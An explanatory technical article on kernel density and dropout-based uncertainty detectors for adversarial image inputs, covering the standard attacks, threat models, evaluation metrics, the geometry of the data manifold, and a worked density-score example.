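# Kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty detectors for adversarial inputs

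## Classifiers, adversarial inputs and how a detector is judged

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. The usual example is a photograph with a faint pattern added to its pixels. A person still sees the same object, but the classifier assigns the photograph to a different class, often with high confidence. Kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty detectors run alongside a classifier and use statistical measures to try to flag such inputs. A kernel density detector measures how much training data lies near the input in the classifier's internal representation. A Bayesian uncertainty detector measures how much the classifier's output varies when parts of the network switch off at random.

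*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) proposed both the kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty detectors, on the assumption that adversarial inputs lie away from natural data. That same year, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues proposed a statistical test for whole batches of inputs, and other researchers defeated all three methods. Almost all of this work concerns image classifiers, and it uses the same few attacks, datasets and measures.

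### From pixels to probabilities

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale picture and three per pixel for a colour one, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A neural network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each result, and many layers then replace negative results with zero, an operation known as ReLU. In symbols, such a layer computes

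$$F^i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(A_i\,F^{i-1}(x) + b_i).$$

A training algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a loss. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

The last layer before the class scores is the final hidden layer, and its activations form the input's feature vector. In a digit classifier that Carlini and Wagner (2016) built for *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, an image of 784 pixels ends up as a feature vector of 200 numbers. One more layer turns those 200 numbers into ten logits, the raw scores for the ten digits. The softmax function then turns the logits $Z(x)$ into probabilities that add up to one:

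$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}.$$

For example, logits of 5, 3 and 0 become probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.6%, so the classifier picks the first class. Raising the first logit from 5 to 15 increases its probability from 88% to just under 100%, and raising it further has almost no effect.

Three collections of images recur in the literature:

- MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels.
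- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) holds colour images of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object such as trucks and airplanes.

Feinman and colleagues' networks correctly labelled 98.7% of clean images from MNIST, 92.2% from SVHN and 82.6% from CIFAR-10. MNIST is the easiest of the three. Carlini and Wagner point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) that nearly all the border pixels of a clean MNIST digit are exactly zero. Typical attacks leave faint traces there. A detector can pick up those traces on MNIST but find nothing comparable on CIFAR-10.

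### Why small changes can flip a label

Suppose a classifier gives a clean image $x$ the label $l$. An untargeted adversarial input is an image $x'$ close to $x$ that receives any label other than $l$. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class $t$ and looks for a nearby $x'$ that receives the label $t$. Researchers measure closeness in three ways. The $L_0$ distance is the number of pixels that differ, the $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any one pixel, and the $L_2$ distance is the Euclidean length of the change. "Distortion" below means the $L_2$ distance unless another is named. On the 0-to-1 scale, changing only one greyscale pixel from black to white gives a distortion of 1.

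Random noise rarely does the same damage, even when it is much larger. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the difference to the way small changes add up. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, with weights of average size $m$, an attacker who moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score will raise it by $\epsilon m n$. With 784 pixels, weights of average size 0.05 and a change of 0.1 per pixel, the score rises by about 3.9, more than the gap between the top two logits in the example above. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. The calculation is exact only for a linear model, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur.

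Adversarial inputs also transfer, meaning that an image made to mislead one network often misleads another, even one with a different design and training data. An attacker can therefore use a substitute network to develop adversarial inputs for the target.

### The standard attacks

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases the loss fastest. An attacker holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead.

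The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step. It moves every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, so as to increase the loss on the correct class:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, this single step raised the error rate of one of their networks to 89.4%.

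*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) replaced the single step with many small ones. Its basic iterative method (BIM) recomputes the gradient after each step and clips the result so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$. Feinman and colleagues used two versions. BIM-A stops as soon as the predicted label changes, and BIM-B continues for a fixed number of steps, well past that point.

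Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure, but it usually starts from a random point within the allowed distance of the clean image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack that used only gradients would do much better. PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

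The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) makes large changes to a few pixels. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) compute how each class output responds to each pixel, alter the pair of pixels that best raises the target class's output while lowering the others, and repeat. On MNIST, the attack made the classifier assign the target class 97% of the time and changed about 32 of the 784 pixels (4%).

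### The Carlini and Wagner attack

The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 searches for the smallest change that works. For a clean image $x$ and a target class $t$, it uses gradient descent to find the image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x'),$$

where

$$\ell(x') = \max\big(\max\{Z(x')_i : i \neq t\} - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big).$$

The first term is the squared distortion. The loss $\ell$ is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, with a minimum of $-\kappa$. It is positive while any other class has a higher logit than the target. Once the target's logit exceeds all the others by at least $\kappa$, the loss stays constant and only the distortion term affects the search, which then moves the image back towards the original.

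The constant $\kappa$ sets how confident the misclassification must be. At $\kappa = 0$, the adversarial input is only just classified as the target. A larger $\kappa$ requires more distortion but makes the input more likely to fool other networks too. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, attacked one and tested the adversarial inputs on the other. The success rate rose steadily with $\kappa$ and levelled off near 100% at about $\kappa = 20$.

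The constant $c$ weighs the change of label against the distortion. If $c$ is too small, the distortion term dominates and the image keeps its old label. Too large a value makes the first steps move towards the target class regardless of distance, and the search ends at an image farther from the original than necessary. In a trial on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but produced larger distortions. The attack therefore finds $c$ by binary search, running the whole descent again for each value.

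The loss uses logits because no single value of $c$ suits a loss on probabilities. For the attack to move away from the clean image at all, $c$ has to be at least about one divided by the slope of the loss there. The softmax function is almost flat around a confidently classified image, so the slope is very small and $c$ must be very large. The slope is much greater near the target class, where the same $c$ makes the loss outweigh the distortion term. For a loss on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average slope of $2^{-20}$ at the clean image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial input, a ratio of about half a million. The target's logit changes almost linearly along the same path. In their comparison on MNIST with randomly chosen targets, the margin loss succeeded every time when computed on logits and 44% of the time when computed on probabilities. An attacker who adds a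 term for a detector's score faces the same scaling problem, and a badly scaled term can make the attack fail against a weak detector, which then appears strong.

Carlini and Wagner also built versions of the attack for the other two distances. Feinman and colleagues used the $L_0$ version in their tests. It runs the $L_2$ attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributes least, until only a small set of changed pixels remains.

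The strength of an attack matters because a defence may stop only weak attacks. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks resist adversarial inputs, cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the Carlini and Wagner attacks succeeded against it on every image.

### What the attacker knows

A detector's results mean little without a statement of what the attacker knows about it. Carlini and Wagner, in their 2017 study of ten detectors, distinguish three cases:

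- An unaware attacker attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. The papers call this "zero-knowledge".
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its owner trained it, but has neither its trained parameters nor the exact training data.
- A white-box attacker knows the classifier and the detector in full, parameters included, and tries to get past both at once. The papers call this "perfect-knowledge".

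The unaware attacker is the easiest to catch, and a detector that misses this attacker's inputs is very unlikely to catch those of the other two. Even with an unaware attacker, the detection rate can depend on the attack used. Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues built a detector by attaching a small neural network to the classifier's inner layers, and it caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA inputs. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of inputs made with their own attack, and it also flagged 28% of clean images.

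A white-box attacker uses gradient descent to minimise a loss that is low only when the classifier gives the wrong label and the detector does not flag the input. A limited-knowledge attacker trains a substitute detector on other data of similar size and quality, runs the white-box attack on the substitute, and relies on the resulting inputs transferring to the real detector. The limited-knowledge test is informative only when the unaware attack fails and the white-box attack succeeds, because otherwise its outcome is already clear. If the detector is separate from the classifier, Carlini and Wagner give even the limited-knowledge attacker full access to the classifier, so that the test measures only what the detector adds.

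### Measuring a detector

Most of these detectors give each input a score and flag the input when its score crosses a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that are flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that are flagged. Loosening the threshold raises both rates.

Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the detector sorts correctly, doesn't show this trade-off. On a test set that is half adversarial, a detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms has an accuracy of 60%, and so does one that catches 90% of attacks but flags 70% of clean inputs. The first might be worth running, but the second would be useless.

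The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it (ROC-AUC) equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen adversarial input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Feinman and colleagues reported their results as ROC-AUC. The weakness of ROC-AUC is that it gives weight to thresholds with false positive rates that no operator would accept. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, and preferably the whole curve.

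Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high when attacks are rare. When Carlini and Wagner tested the dropout-based uncertainty detector against FGSM and JSMA on MNIST, it caught 96% of the adversarial inputs with a false positive rate below 1%. Suppose a detector with a true positive rate of 96% and a false positive rate of exactly 1% screens 10,000 inputs, of which 10 are adversarial. On average, it catches 9.6 of the 10 and also flags about 100 of the 9,990 clean inputs, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. Catching all 10 would barely change that figure, but lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to nearly half. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) made the same argument about software that monitors computer networks for break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor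 for such systems. The ROC curve does not show the problem, because each of its two rates is calculated within one class and so does not depend on how rare attacks are.

A white-box attacker can often push the success rate close to 100%, so researchers also measure the average distortion the attack needs with and without the detector. A detector that forces the attacker to make visible changes is of some use even if every attack eventually succeeds. Adding a few per cent to an invisible change achieves very little.

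## The claim that adversarial inputs lie off the data manifold

Natural images occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible images, almost all of which look like static. Filling the 784 pixels of an MNIST image with random values, for example, would almost never produce a digit. Researchers usually picture natural images as lying on a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Moving along the surface turns one natural image into another, for example by making a handwritten digit thicker or more slanted, while moving off it adds patterns that pens and cameras do not produce.

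A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the natural images of one class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions. Nearly every direction from a natural image therefore leads off the manifold. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) explained adversarial inputs by the number of extra dimensions, called the codimension. A classifier may label points on the manifold well but mislabel points near it, and an attacker has many directions in which to look for such points.

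If adversarial inputs lie off the data manifold, measuring how close an input is to natural data should reveal them. The 2017 detectors relied on this idea, but not all earlier explanations of adversarial inputs placed them off the manifold.

### Pockets and tilted boundaries

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that their networks did well on test images, yet almost every test image had a misclassified image very close to it. To explain this apparent contradiction, they suggested that adversarial inputs have an extremely low probability, so a test set hardly ever contains one, but are spread densely through the space, as the rational numbers are among the real numbers. They offered this only as a possible explanation and wrote that they did not know how often such inputs occur. Later papers call the regions containing these inputs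 "pockets".

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, showed that the analogy between adversarial inputs and rational numbers is at least coherent. Their example is a classifier that sorts real numbers into positive and negative, getting every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes any random test, but every number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. They objected that nobody had explained why training should produce such a strange rule.

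Tanay and Griffin proposed instead that adversarial inputs exist where the class boundary lies close to the data manifold. A small example shows how this can happen without loss of accuracy. Suppose natural inputs have two coordinates, the second always 0, with one class at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0). A classifier that checks whether $x_1 + w x_2$ is positive labels both classes correctly for any $w$. But the distance from each class to the boundary is $1/\sqrt{1+w^2}$, which is 1 for $w = 0$ and only about 0.1 for $w = 10$. At $w = 10$, the boundary is tilted close to the data, and the shortest path across it runs almost entirely along the second coordinate, in which natural inputs never vary.

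If adversarial inputs come from a tilted boundary, they lie beside the natural data, and a detector could in principle measure their distance from it. The detector might have no such distance to measure if they come from pockets, because pockets could lie among the natural data.

Recent measurements are evidence against isolated pockets of adversarial inputs. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the nearest point on the class boundary around each. They then searched in a direction at right angles to the first, and continued in this way through 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and in an ordinarily trained network the changes became visible only beyond the 50th direction. Random mixtures of the directions usually met the boundary at similar distances,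 although Paiton and colleagues could count only the mixtures that gave valid pixel values, which were at least 40% of them for this network. These results fit a boundary that runs close to the data, because an isolated pocket would not extend so far in so many directions at once.

### Three cases and two scores

Feinman and colleagues inferred that an adversarial change must push an image off the data manifold. Earlier work had shown that careful movement along the manifold can turn an image into one of another class, whereas an adversarial change leaves the true class as it was. The conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because movement along the manifold can also leave the true class unchanged. For example, a 3 with a thicker stroke is still a 3, and a classifier might still get it wrong.

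Having assumed that adversarial inputs lie off the manifold, they distinguished three positions that such an input could take. Each class has its own part of the manifold, and the position is relative to the part that belongs to the wrong class, the one that the classifier assigns:

- The input is far from the wrong class's part of the manifold. It has crossed the class boundary into empty space.
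- The input is near the wrong class's part but not on it, and far from the class boundary. Feinman and colleagues drew this as a pocket in the wrong class's region.
- The input is near the wrong class's part and also near the boundary. In their drawing, the two classes lie close together and the input sits between them.

The kernel density score was meant to detect inputs that lie far from the training data. It compares an input with the training data of the class that the classifier assigns, and an input far from all of that data gets a low score. Feinman and colleagues expected it to do poorly when the input lies very near the wrong class, so they added a dropout-based uncertainty score. Uncertainty should be high near a decision boundary, where small changes to the network can change the predicted class.

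An input in a pocket is harder to detect with either score. Nearby training data of the wrong class raises its density, and it is far from the boundary, so the network's uncertainty should be low. Feinman and colleagues acknowledged that this is a significant difficulty. Their approach therefore depended on attacks mostly producing the other two kinds of input, and the geometric argument gives no reason to expect this from an attacker who knows about the detector.

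### The argument from distributions

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, reached a similar conclusion without a geometric argument. They considered three distributions for each class. $D_{\text{real}}$ is the true distribution of the class's inputs, $D_{\text{train}}$ is the approximation that a classifier learns from a limited training set, and $D_{\text{adv}}$ is the distribution of adversarial inputs that truly belong to the class. An altered picture of a 3 still shows a 3, so they took $D_{\text{adv}}$ to be consistent with $D_{\text{real}}$. But they argued that $D_{\text{adv}}$ must differ from $D_{\text{train}}$, because otherwise the classifier would label the adversarial inputs correctly. Some statistical tests can detect any difference between two distributions if the samples are large enough, so such a test should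 be able to detect adversarial inputs.

The test does not have access to $D_{\text{train}}$ in this sense. It compares suspicious inputs with actual training data, which come from $D_{\text{real}}$, so it works only if adversarial inputs differ from real data. The argument shows that they differ from what the classifier has learned, but its premise is that they are consistent with real data.

Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network mislabels about 17% of clean test images. If adversarial inputs followed the same distribution as clean ones, it would mislabel about 17% of them too. A successful attack makes it mislabel nearly all of them, so the distributions must differ.

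This conclusion is correct but weak, because the same reasoning applies to clean test images that the network misclassifies. The network gets every one of those images wrong, so as a group they follow a different distribution from clean images in general. Yet each one is an ordinary, unaltered photograph. An input can therefore be misclassified without lying outside natural data.

Even if clean and adversarial inputs follow different distributions, a single adversarial input may still be hard to recognise. Suppose that some measurement follows a bell curve with mean 0 for clean inputs and mean 0.5 for adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If both kinds are equally common, the best possible rule for a single input is to call it adversarial when the measurement exceeds 0.25, and that rule is right only 60% of the time. The same rule applied to the average of 100 inputs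 of one kind is right more than 99% of the time. Grosse and colleagues recognised that their test can detect that a batch contains adversarial inputs but cannot identify which ones they are, so they also trained classifiers with an extra output class for adversarial inputs. The number of inputs the test needs has to be found by experiment, and their argument sets no upper limit on it.

The literature of 2017 thus contains three claims that are easy to confuse:

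- **Pixel space:** an adversarial image lies farther from the manifold of natural images than a clean image does.
- **Feature space:** few training points lie near the adversarial input's feature vector in the final hidden layer.
- **Batches:** a collection of adversarial inputs follows a different distribution from a collection of clean inputs.

The argument from error rates establishes only the claim about batches. The claim about pixel space does not imply the claim about feature space, because a network can map very different images to similar feature vectors. In feature space, an image with unnatural pixels can end up in the middle of the wrong class's training data. Carlini and Wagner later found that adversarial inputs often had a higher density score than the originals. Feinman and colleagues measured density in the final hidden layer because they expected deep layers to flatten the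 manifold into a simpler shape. But a network learns that flattening from natural images, and its training does not require it to keep unnatural images separate from them.

### Errors on a known manifold

For photographs, nobody knows exactly where the manifold is. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem by creating a dataset whose manifold is exactly two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The points are spread evenly over each sphere, and the classifier has to decide which sphere a point belongs to.

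Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million more without finding an error. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent, rescaling the point to its original length after every step so that it stayed on its sphere and its correct label never changed. The attack still found errors. On the inner sphere, the mean distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

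These errors contradict the assumption that an adversarial input must lie off the manifold. They are also a problem for any density-based detector. All points on a sphere are equally probable, so even a detector that used the exact density of the data would give a misclassified point the same score as its correctly classified neighbours. Gal and Smith later ran an experiment on images with a known density.

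Gilmer and colleagues also proved that errors of this kind are unavoidable for any classifier that is slightly inaccurate on the spheres. If a classifier labels a share $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance $d(E)$ from a random point to its set of errors $E$ satisfies

$$d(E) \le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has a share $p$ of its area to the left. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. An error rate of one in ten million still gives only about 0.23. The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's area lies near its equator. The arrangement that keeps errors as far as possible from everything else is a single cap around one pole, and even a cap with 1% of the area reaches nearly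 to the equator. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to this limit.

The effect depends on the number of dimensions. The attack found no errors when the same training procedure was used in fewer than 100 dimensions. A simpler network, whose class boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned a perfect solution with unlimited training points. With one million training points, it learned an ellipsoid of the wrong shape in most of its 500 dimensions. These errors in shape nearly always cancelled out, and Gilmer and colleagues estimated that the network would misclassify at most about one point in 100 billion. An attacker could still search for the rare points where the errors in shape add up.

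Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial inputs by itself. The sphere result proves that errors close to typical inputs can lie on the manifold, but it does not establish whether ordinary attacks on images find such errors.

### How ordinary attacks leave the manifold

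Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built an image dataset with a known manifold. A program drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, then randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. For each adversarial image, they searched for the program settings that best reproduced it, keeping the letter and font fixed. The closest image was almost always the original test image. The distance from the adversarial image to the manifold was therefore about equal to the size of the attacker's change, so the attack had left the manifold almost at a right angle. They found the same on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the manifold around each image from its 50 nearest neighbours.

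They also looked for adversarial inputs on the manifold by changing the program's settings instead of the pixels. For real images, they trained a generative model for each class and changed its latent code. These attacks succeeded on all the datasets, though adversarial inputs were much harder to find this way. For real images, the adversarial inputs lay only on a learned approximation of the manifold, and some looked unnatural.

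When Stutz and colleagues raised the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, the classifier's test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial inputs are cases in which the classifier has failed to generalise. A detector that looks for distance from natural data has no basis for flagging such inputs, but a more accurate classifier has fewer of them.

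The right angle is less informative than it appears, because random noise would also leave the manifold at almost a right angle. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) calculated in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that a random change in a space of $n$ dimensions is about $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as long as its component along a manifold of $k$ dimensions. In the experiment with letters, $n$ is 784 and $k$ is 6, because the program has six settings to vary once the letter and font are fixed. A random change would therefore have only about 9% of its length along the manifold.

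Shamir and colleagues made this comparison on real images. Their largest dataset was ImageNet, which consists of photographs of many kinds of objects. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. They measured how much of each adversarial change ran along the manifold, and how much larger the change had to be when they confined the attack to the manifold.

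| Dataset | Image dimensions | Manifold dimensions | Length ratio, random change | Length ratio, adversarial change | Distance when confined to the manifold, relative to an ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 times |

The length ratio is the length of the whole change divided by the length of its component along the manifold. On CIFAR-10, adversarial changes pointed slightly more off the manifold than random changes did. On MNIST and ImageNet, they pointed more along the manifold than random changes did, which is the opposite of what would happen if adversarial changes favored off-manifold directions.

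Shamir and colleagues nevertheless concluded that networks rely mainly on off-manifold directions, because the component along the manifold contributed only 2% to 8% of the effect on the logits. But a similarly small share follows from the length ratios if a network is roughly linear near an image and the attacker follows its gradient. The component's share is then one divided by the square of the length ratio, or about 3% to 7%. Under the same approximation, an attack confined to the manifold must go farther by a factor equal to the length ratio, and the last two columns of the table agree fairly well. The measurements therefore confirm that ordinary adversarial changes lie mostly off the manifold, but the number of available directions is enough to explain this.

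Random noise also moves an input mostly off the manifold, but it rarely changes the label. A detector that measured only distance from the manifold would flag harmless noise along with attacks.

The displacement is also hard to measure directly in practice. In Shamir and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, an ordinary attack needed a distortion of about 0.3, while the autoencoder's reconstruction of a clean image differed from the image by 7.88 on average. The learned manifold could indicate a direction, but it was much too far from the clean images to show whether an image had moved by 0.3.

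Shamir and colleagues argued that the class boundary is so close because training first pulls it towards the manifold and then pushes shallow dimples into it, so that each training image ends up on the correct side. An attacker therefore only has to cross a dimple. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few passes through the training data and then stopped falling, as their explanation predicts.

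Salvatore and colleagues attribute the closeness to the size of the region that a network assigns to each class. They started from images of random noise and adjusted the pixels until a CIFAR-10 network assigned a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. By one measure, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions. That figure is partly due to the method, since random noise already varies in every dimension. But the network was confident about the final images even though they still looked like noise. A region that extends this widely is likely to come close to any given photograph. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions resisted attacks better.

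This picture supports the view that most misclassified images lie off the manifold. It also allows a network to be highly confident in the wrong class even when the pixels resemble no natural image, so a detector that uses the network's internal features may detect nothing unusual.

### Displacement in feature space

Researchers still apply the claim that adversarial inputs lie off the manifold to newer models. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to vision-language models, which convert images and text into vectors called embeddings, placing a picture close to its caption. The paper proves that an adversarial embedding has a greater average distance to clean embeddings than a clean one does. But the proof assumes that clean embeddings lie within some distance $\alpha$ of a manifold and adversarial ones at least three times as far away. It also assumes that the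 attacker tries to move an embedding as far as possible from the clean distribution, whereas real attackers want a wrong answer, which may not require moving the embedding that far.

In these experiments, the attackers did not know about the detector, and detection depended heavily on which layer they targeted. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues computed their density and nearest-neighbour scores from the output of the image encoder, the part of the model that processes the picture. When an attack on the model ALBEF targeted that output, the kernel density score separated adversarial from clean ImageNet inputs with an ROC-AUC of 96.8%. When the attack targeted a later layer that combines image and text, the ROC-AUC fell to 66.8%. For the average distance to the nearest neighbours, it fell from 98.6% to 51.9%, which is close to guessing. On another model, TCL, the distance score had an ROC-AUC of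 32.9% against an attack on the layer that combines image and text, in a task that matches images with captions. A value below 50% means that adversarial inputs tended to lie closer to the clean data than clean inputs did.

Attackers who knew about the detector could reduce the displacement on purpose. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues added the detector's score to the attacker's loss, computing the score from a different batch of clean inputs than the detector used. In the caption-matching task, the ROC-AUC of the nearest-neighbour score on ALBEF fell from 99.8% to 51.4%. The ROC-AUC of a score based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance often remained higher, at 83.8% on one version of CLIP, but fell to 31.6% on another. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe the method as robust to such attacks, but the nearest-neighbour results do not support this.

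An image can also look natural and still have unusual features. *NatADiff* (2025) used a diffusion model to make natural-looking pictures that a classifier gets wrong. These are adversarial in a broader sense than elsewhere in the literature, because they are new pictures rather than slightly altered copies. In two-dimensional maps of the classifier's features, the pictures formed clusters between the true class and the wrong one. This resembles the third of Feinman and colleagues' cases, except that these images were made to look natural. The maps are only suggestive, because reducing many dimensions to two distorts distances.

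Among recent work, *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which detects adversarial inputs by comparing batches, examines the claim most directly for batches. It states that attacks systematically push inputs off the clean data manifold and that this changes how widely the inputs' feature vectors spread. Zhou and colleagues designed one statistic to measure this change and another to measure how strongly features react to added noise, a reaction that should be greater near a class boundary. An appendix examines both effects.

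Its first part uses a classifier with two-dimensional inputs and a straight boundary. When Zhou and colleagues increased the spread of a batch of 50 points from 0.05 to 0.40 without changing the points' distance from the boundary, the spread statistic rose from 0.004 to 0.218 and the noise statistic stayed at zero. When they moved the points closer to the boundary, from 0.50 to 0.02, the noise statistic rose from zero to 1.64 and the spread statistic stayed near 0.003. So each statistic measures what they designed it to measure. But the points do not lie on a lower-dimensional manifold, so they cannot move off one.

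The second part uses real attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, with no pixel changed by more than 1/255 of its range. Zhou and colleagues compared the spread of adversarial and clean feature vectors in the final hidden layer, and recorded how often the spread statistic flagged a batch of 50 adversarial inputs:

| Attack | Change in feature spread | Share of adversarial batches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (a combination of several attacks) | 0.046 | 26% |
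| Carlini and Wagner | 0.070 | 51% |
| PGD | 0.080 | 65% |
| FGSM | 0.140 | 79% |

The statistic flagged more batches when the spread of the feature vectors changed more. FGSM, the single-step attack, changed the spread most, and AutoAttack changed it least. But the feature vectors in a batch can become more or less scattered without any of them lying unusually far from the training data. Zhou and colleagues also recorded only the size of the change, not its direction, so adversarial feature vectors that bunched together more tightly than clean ones would produce the same figures as vectors that scattered away from them.

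## Density estimates in the final hidden layer

The kernel density score uses kernel density estimation, a statistical technique from the 1960s. *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances* (Chen, 2017) describes the technique as smoothing each data point into a bump and adding up the bumps. The total is high where many points lie close together and low where there are few. The kernel is the shape of each bump, and the bandwidth sets its width.

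### How the detector computes the score

The detector needs a trained classifier and its training images. Before use, the owner runs every training image through the network with dropout switched off and stores the feature vectors, grouped by correct label. The detector then handles a new input $x$ in four steps:

1. Run $x$ through the network and record its feature vector $\phi(x)$ and its predicted class $t$.
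2. Measure the Euclidean distance from $\phi(x)$ to each stored vector of class $t$.
3. Turn each distance into a kernel value between 0 and 1, and average the values.
4. Flag the input if the average is below a threshold.

In symbols, the score is

$$\hat{K}(x, X_t) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $X_t$ is the set of training images of class $t$, $|X_t|$ is their number and $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. A training image with exactly the same features as the input contributes 1 to the sum. One at a distance of $\sigma$ contributes 0.37, and one at $3\sigma$ contributes only 0.0001.

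Carlini and Wagner print the formula without the minus sign. This must be a misprint, because distant training points would then contribute the most, and a rule that flags low scores would pass the most unusual inputs. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), which uses the same score, includes the sign. Feinman and colleagues divide by $|X_t|$ in their general definition but mistakenly omit the division in their formula for features. Without it, inputs assigned to larger classes would tend to get higher scores.

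Feinman and colleagues set the threshold on the negative logarithm of the score, so high values are suspicious. The logarithm preserves the order of the inputs and makes very small scores easier to handle. With the bandwidth they used for CIFAR-10, the kernel value for a training point just over 10 away is so small that a computer's standard number format would round it to zero.

### A worked example

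Suppose that the bandwidth is 1 and the predicted class has only three stored vectors. A clean input lies at distances 1, 1 and 2 from them. Its score is

$$\frac{e^{-1}+e^{-1}+e^{-4}}{3} \approx \frac{0.368+0.368+0.018}{3} \approx 0.251,$$

and the negative logarithm is 1.38. An adversarial input that receives the same label lies at distances 3, 3 and 4. Its score is

$$\frac{e^{-9}+e^{-9}+e^{-16}}{3} \approx 0.00008,$$

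with a negative logarithm of 9.4. A threshold of 5 on the negative logarithm would pass the first input and flag the second.

On average, the adversarial input is 2.5 times as far from the three stored vectors as the clean input, but its score is about 3,000 times lower. The farthest stored vector contributes only 2.4% of the clean input's score and 0.05% of the adversarial input's.

### Why the detector uses features and the predicted class

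Feinman and colleagues expected the data manifold to be flatter in deep layers. A flatter manifold suits kernel density estimates, because the kernels spread equally in all directions and place density along the straight lines between neighbouring points. On a curved manifold, those lines pass through regions with no data.

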